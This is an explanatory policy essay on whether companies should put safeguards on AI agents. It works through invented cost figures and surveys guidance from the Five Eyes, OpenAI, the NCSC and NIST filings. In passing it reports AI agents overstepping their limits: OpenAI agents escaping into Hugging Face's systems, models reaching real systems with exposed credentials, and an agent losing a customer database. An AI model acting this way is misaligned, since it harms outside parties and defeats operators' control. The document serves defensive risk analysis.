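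### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose an agent without safeguards saves a company 20 hours of work a week, worth $41,600 a year at $40 an hour. The company estimates a 10% chance of a serious incident each year. Narrow credentials, approval gates and monitoring would halve the saving to $20,800 but reduce the chance of an incident to 1%.

The expected result for a year is the saving minus the expected loss, which is the chance of an incident multiplied by what it would cost. If an incident would cost $500,000, the expected result for the agent without safeguards is $41,600 − 0.10 × $500,000, or a loss of $8,400.

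| Loss from a serious incident | Expected result without safeguards | Expected result with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $36,600 | $20,300 |
| $500,000 | −$8,400 | $15,800 |

The safeguards cost $20,800 a year and lower the chance of an incident by nine percentage points. They pay for themselves if an incident would cost more than about $231,000 ($20,800 ÷ 0.09).

If the company doesn't use the agent, its expected net gain is zero. That is better than using the agent without safeguards if an incident would cost more than $416,000, and better than using it with safeguards if an incident would cost more than $2.08 million.

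Safeguards are worth buying only if they cut the risk by a larger proportion than they cut the saving. Suppose these safeguards halved both the saving and the chance of an incident. The expected result would then be halved too, however large the loss from an incident. If the agent was worth having without the safeguards, adding them would halve the company's expected gain. Otherwise the company would still expect a loss, and would do better not to use the agent.

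Pricing safeguards separately also helps, because some cost far less than others. Suppose the company spends one hour a week, or $2,080 a year, removing stray keys and keeping deletions reversible, and this alone reduces the chance of an incident to 4%. The expected result is then $37,520 if an incident would cost $50,000 and $19,520 if it would cost $500,000, which in each case is better than both columns of the table. The remaining safeguards would cost another $18,720 a year and lower the chance by three more percentage points, so they would pay for themselves only if an incident would cost more than $624,000.

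### Unknown probabilities and ruinous losses

Few companies could say whether their chance of an incident is closer to 1% or 10%. Public collections of incidents don't help much, because nobody counts the uneventful runs. If the chances in the example were 3% without safeguards and 0.3% with them, the break-even loss would rise to about $770,000. If they were 30% and 3%, it would fall to about $77,000.

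A company learns slowly about rare events from its own experience. If the chance of an incident is 10% a year, a company has a 59% chance of having none in five years, and its managers might reasonably conclude that they never needed safeguards. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below 1%, they would need about 300 years without an incident, or one incident-free year across 300 similar agents.

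An expected result is also an average over good and bad outcomes. It is a sensible guide for a large company that runs hundreds of agents and can absorb a few losses, but a small company may not survive its first loss. Suppose an incident would cost $200,000 and the company has $150,000 in reserve. The expected result is slightly better without safeguards, at $21,600 a year compared with $18,800. But over five years, the company would have a 41% chance of an incident that bankrupts it, compared with about 5% if it paid for the safeguards. Most owners would give up $2,800 a year to reduce the risk that much.

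### Keeping agents to low-risk work

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment "over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature.

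A good reason to follow this advice is that probabilities are hard to estimate. The agencies think that gaps in today's tests can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. A company that can't estimate how likely an incident is may still be able to estimate how bad it could be, and choose tasks where it would do little harm. An agent that sorts public documents, for example, can make many mistakes without hurting anyone. The agencies also suggest reducing or eliminating low-value processes instead of automating them. If nobody reads a weekly report, the company can stop writing it, which saves all the time spent on it and leaves no agent to secure.

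But a lot of valuable work involves sensitive data. Figma's security agents would fail the test, because investigating an alert means reading data from company systems. A company that followed the advice strictly would give up that kind of gain no matter how good its safeguards were.

Low-risk tasks can also be hard to identify. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission to NIST from the think tank CNAS, argues that two agents built on the same model can carry radically different risks depending on how people deploy them. An agent that analyses customer records in a sandbox and cannot send anything out may be safer than a calendar assistant that reads strangers' invitations and can email anyone.

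The agencies probably mean low-risk work as a starting point rather than a permanent limit. They also recommend phased deployment, in which an agent gradually gets more access and autonomy, and they want a person to approve high-impact actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would rarely take. They don't say how much evidence a company needs before it gives an agent riskier work.

### Widening access as evidence grows

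OpenAI also advises companies to start with a clearly defined purpose and limited access, but it puts more emphasis on how to expand the agent's role afterward. As a company gains evidence that its limits on the agent work, it can consider giving the agent more to do. Before doing so, it should write down how the agent could fail or be abused, what could influence the agent's decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. It should also hold drills before allowing broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

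OpenAI cares about convenience mainly because people get around controls that make legitimate work difficult. In the invented example, suppose the safeguards annoy staff so much that they move a fifth of the work to their own tool, which has none of the company's safeguards. If risk is proportional to the amount of work, the yearly chance of an incident rises from 1% to 2.8%. If an incident costs $500,000, the expected result falls from $15,800 to about $11,000, even after counting the extra time that staff save with their own tool.

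That is still far better than having no safeguards, so the argument supports making controls easier to use more than removing them. The result could be worse if the staff's own tool was more dangerous than an unguarded company agent, for example because the security team didn't know it existed. OpenAI gives no figures for how often staff switch tools this way, and because it sells agents, it benefits when companies give agents more to do.

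A year without a serious incident is weak evidence that such incidents are rare, but a company that follows OpenAI's advice can test a particular limit much faster. Suppose a security team tries 300 times to make an agent send a fake customer file to an outside address, and the network blocks every attempt. The team can then be fairly confident that the limit stops at least 99% of attempts like those. It learns much less about kinds of attack it didn't think of, such as the ones OpenAI's agents used to escape.

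### Trusting agents with live secrets

Some engineers already give their agents much more access. In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, Jake Gold (2026) says that he lets his agents use his server keys, his email password and other important secrets. He has run computer infrastructure for decades, and he knows that his agents take in outside material, have access to private data and can send information out.

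Gold gains a lot from giving his agents access to live systems. When something breaks, they can investigate the outage, read the logs, install a fix and check that it worked. Without that access, he would have to do those steps himself. He compares an agent to an inexperienced colleague, who might install malware or fall for a phishing email but still gets the access the job requires.

He doesn't recommend this for every agent. He uses only leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which he considers hard to trick, and says he wouldn't have given older models so much access. He also says that opening a stranger's project with an agent that has this much access would be a very bad idea. He runs his agents in containers, which isolate them and limit the damage when one deletes the wrong folder, but he doesn't rely on containers to stop a hijacked agent.

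The comparison with a colleague is reasonable for ordinary mistakes. It works less well for attacks, because an attacker can practise on a copy of a popular agent but not on a new employee. Gold uses Anthropic's Fable models, and the automated attacker Shade often succeeded against Fable 5.1 on coding tasks after practising on them. Real attackers would usually know less about his setup, but he has a lot to lose if one succeeds.

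Gold may still be making a good decision for himself. He understands his systems, and his agents save him work that only an expert could do, so his saving may be larger and his risk smaller than in the invented example. A company that copied his permissions without his expertise would benefit less and take on more risk. Gold is also only one engineer, and he builds AI infrastructure at Clor, the company behind the secret vault he uses.

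Gold and the Five Eyes agencies disagree more about timing than about principles. He writes that least privilege would be ideal, and that controls may one day be precise enough to make it practical without constantly getting in the way. He also argues that assuming we will always need tight controls is a bet against dramatic improvements in models. Better models should certainly make fewer mistakes, but it is harder to predict whether they will also be safer from attack, because attackers will have better models too.

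### Whether defenders need fast agents

Attackers already use agents widely. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine cheap AI models with automated tools that other people wrote for security testing. These tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. According to the NCSC, a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes".

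On December 1, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Two models had just solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

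If an attacker can exploit a flaw within minutes, a company that takes a day to approve a repair is also taking a risk. A slow safeguard can therefore sometimes raise the chance of an incident, which is the best argument for letting defensive agents act quickly. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of some agents looking for weaknesses in an organisation's own systems while others detect and contain breaches at machine speed.

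Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One reason is probably that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target, whereas a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong server causes an outage. Chismon thinks ideas for autonomous defence are not yet mature enough to rely on, though the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders can do a lot to change this.

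Most companies also have simpler ways to protect themselves. The NCSC says that the weaknesses attackers exploit are not new, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. A company with forgotten keys on its machines would probably gain more from removing them than from buying an agent to watch for intruders. A defensive agent with access to every system would also be a very attractive target.

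Agents can provide some of the benefit of speed without any power over live systems. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that AI helps people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. Linux developers alone had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Agents can look for flaws and prepare fixes in a copy of the code, and they can read logs without being able to change anything, as a model did when Hugging Face investigated the intrusion into its systems.

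For cases that need a fast response, the company can decide in advance which actions an agent may take alone. OpenAI would limit automated responses to clearly bounded containment measures that the company has already approved, and leave ambiguous cases to people. For example, an agent might disconnect a suspicious laptop for an hour. This could stop an attack at three in the morning, and a mistake would lose one employee an hour of work. Disconnecting the payment system by mistake would do far more harm, so a person should probably make that decision.

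In its July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate similarly encourages organisations to keep adopting AI for security, but to start with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy only as confidence grows.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

Other parties can bear part of the loss, which the calculation so far has treated as entirely the company's own. When PocketOS lost its database, car rental firms had to rebuild their bookings by hand, and when OpenAI's agents escaped, Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion. According to Martin's article on Chismon's warning, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The developers ran those tests for their own purposes, and the owners of the systems had not agreed to take part.

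Suppose a serious incident would cost the company $50,000 and its customers $450,000. The company's expected result is $36,600 a year without safeguards and $20,300 with them, so it gains $16,300 a year by leaving them out. Doing so raises its customers' expected loss from $4,500 to $45,000 a year. Safeguards are worth having when customers' losses are included, but a company that considers only its own finances won't buy them.

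Some harm to outsiders is also hard to express in money. Hayum and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes control of a hospital's database agent and uses it to leak patients' records. The hospital might pay a fine and improve its security, but it can't make the records private again.

Outsiders can benefit from agents too. A hospital that spends less time on paperwork may see patients sooner, and an agent that repairs a website at night helps the site's users. A full calculation would include these gains, which might outweigh the expected harm. But the patients whose records leak may not be the ones who got earlier appointments, and probably no patient had a say in how much access the agent got.

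If contracts or courts made the company pay the full $500,000, safeguards would be in its financial interest. But a company can't pay more than it has, so a small firm whose agent could do millions of dollars of damage might take risks that a richer firm wouldn't. This is an argument for insurance, or for rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

### What rules to ask for

NIST's request for information in January 2026 drew more than 80 substantive comments. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these concerns hold back adoption. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, expects companies and the public to adopt agents more readily once the security problems are solved. Hayum and colleagues expect adoption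 either to stall because of excessive caution or to continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction.

If that is right, safeguards can increase the gains from agents. A cautious hospital that would never deploy an unguarded agent saves nothing without safeguards, so even half the saving is a gain. In the invented example, at a loss of $500,000, safeguards raise its expected result from zero to $15,800.

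The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because NIST had asked directly whether security was a barrier, and many of the companies that replied sell security products. *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association*, a filing from a technology trade group, says the main obstacle to adoption is old computer systems without the interfaces an agent needs to connect safely. The responses therefore show that security matters to many organisations, but not how much adoption security concerns prevent.

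CCIA also warns that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone much safer. It wants the government to define the required safety outcomes and let companies choose how to achieve them. It argues that requiring a person to approve every action would undermine the efficiency that makes agents worth using, although it does want people to confirm consequential or irreversible actions. Approval requests show why a detailed rule might be a mistake, since requiring one for every action would make companies put a lot of time into a check that people often perform badly.

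Serious incidents are rare, so under a rule about outcomes, a regulator could wait years to find out that a company's agents were unsafe, and by then customers might already have lost their data. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether each agent has its own credential. Some requirements for specific safeguards like this might not meet much resistance. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary of the filings, reports that several companies, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, argued that every agent system needs at least one fixed limit outside the model.

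Trade associations mostly asked NIST for voluntary guidance. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that voluntary standards often become hard to avoid, because courts use them to judge negligence, governments write them into purchasing requirements, and insurers consider them when deciding whom to cover. This could make companies weigh harm to outsiders more heavily without a new law.

A standard could also burden small firms. If it requires every firm to spend $100,000 a year on monitoring, a firm with 100 agents pays $1,000 per agent, while a firm with five pays $20,000. That is almost as much as the agent in the invented example saves with its safeguards. The trade group ACT warned NIST that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small developers.

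According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, researchers at Princeton argue that critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, needs a much stricter standard of 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. If reliability means the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, an agent doing 400 tasks a day would fail about 146 times a year at 99.9% and once or twice a year at 99.999%. Demonstrating the higher figure would take about 300,000 consecutive tasks without a failure, or roughly two years of work at that pace.

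Very high reliability requirements are easy to justify where one failure could cut off electricity to people who never chose to rely on an agent. But the public needs the whole system to be reliable, and the agent is only one part of it. If an agent gets 99% of its tasks right and a separate check catches 99% of its mistakes, only one task in 10,000 goes wrong, for a reliability of 99.99%. The system will be less reliable than that if the check tends to miss the same cases the agent gets wrong, as a second copy of the same model might. The required reliability also depends on what the agent can do. An agent that suggests when to service a pump can safely be wrong much more often than one that opens and closes the valves.
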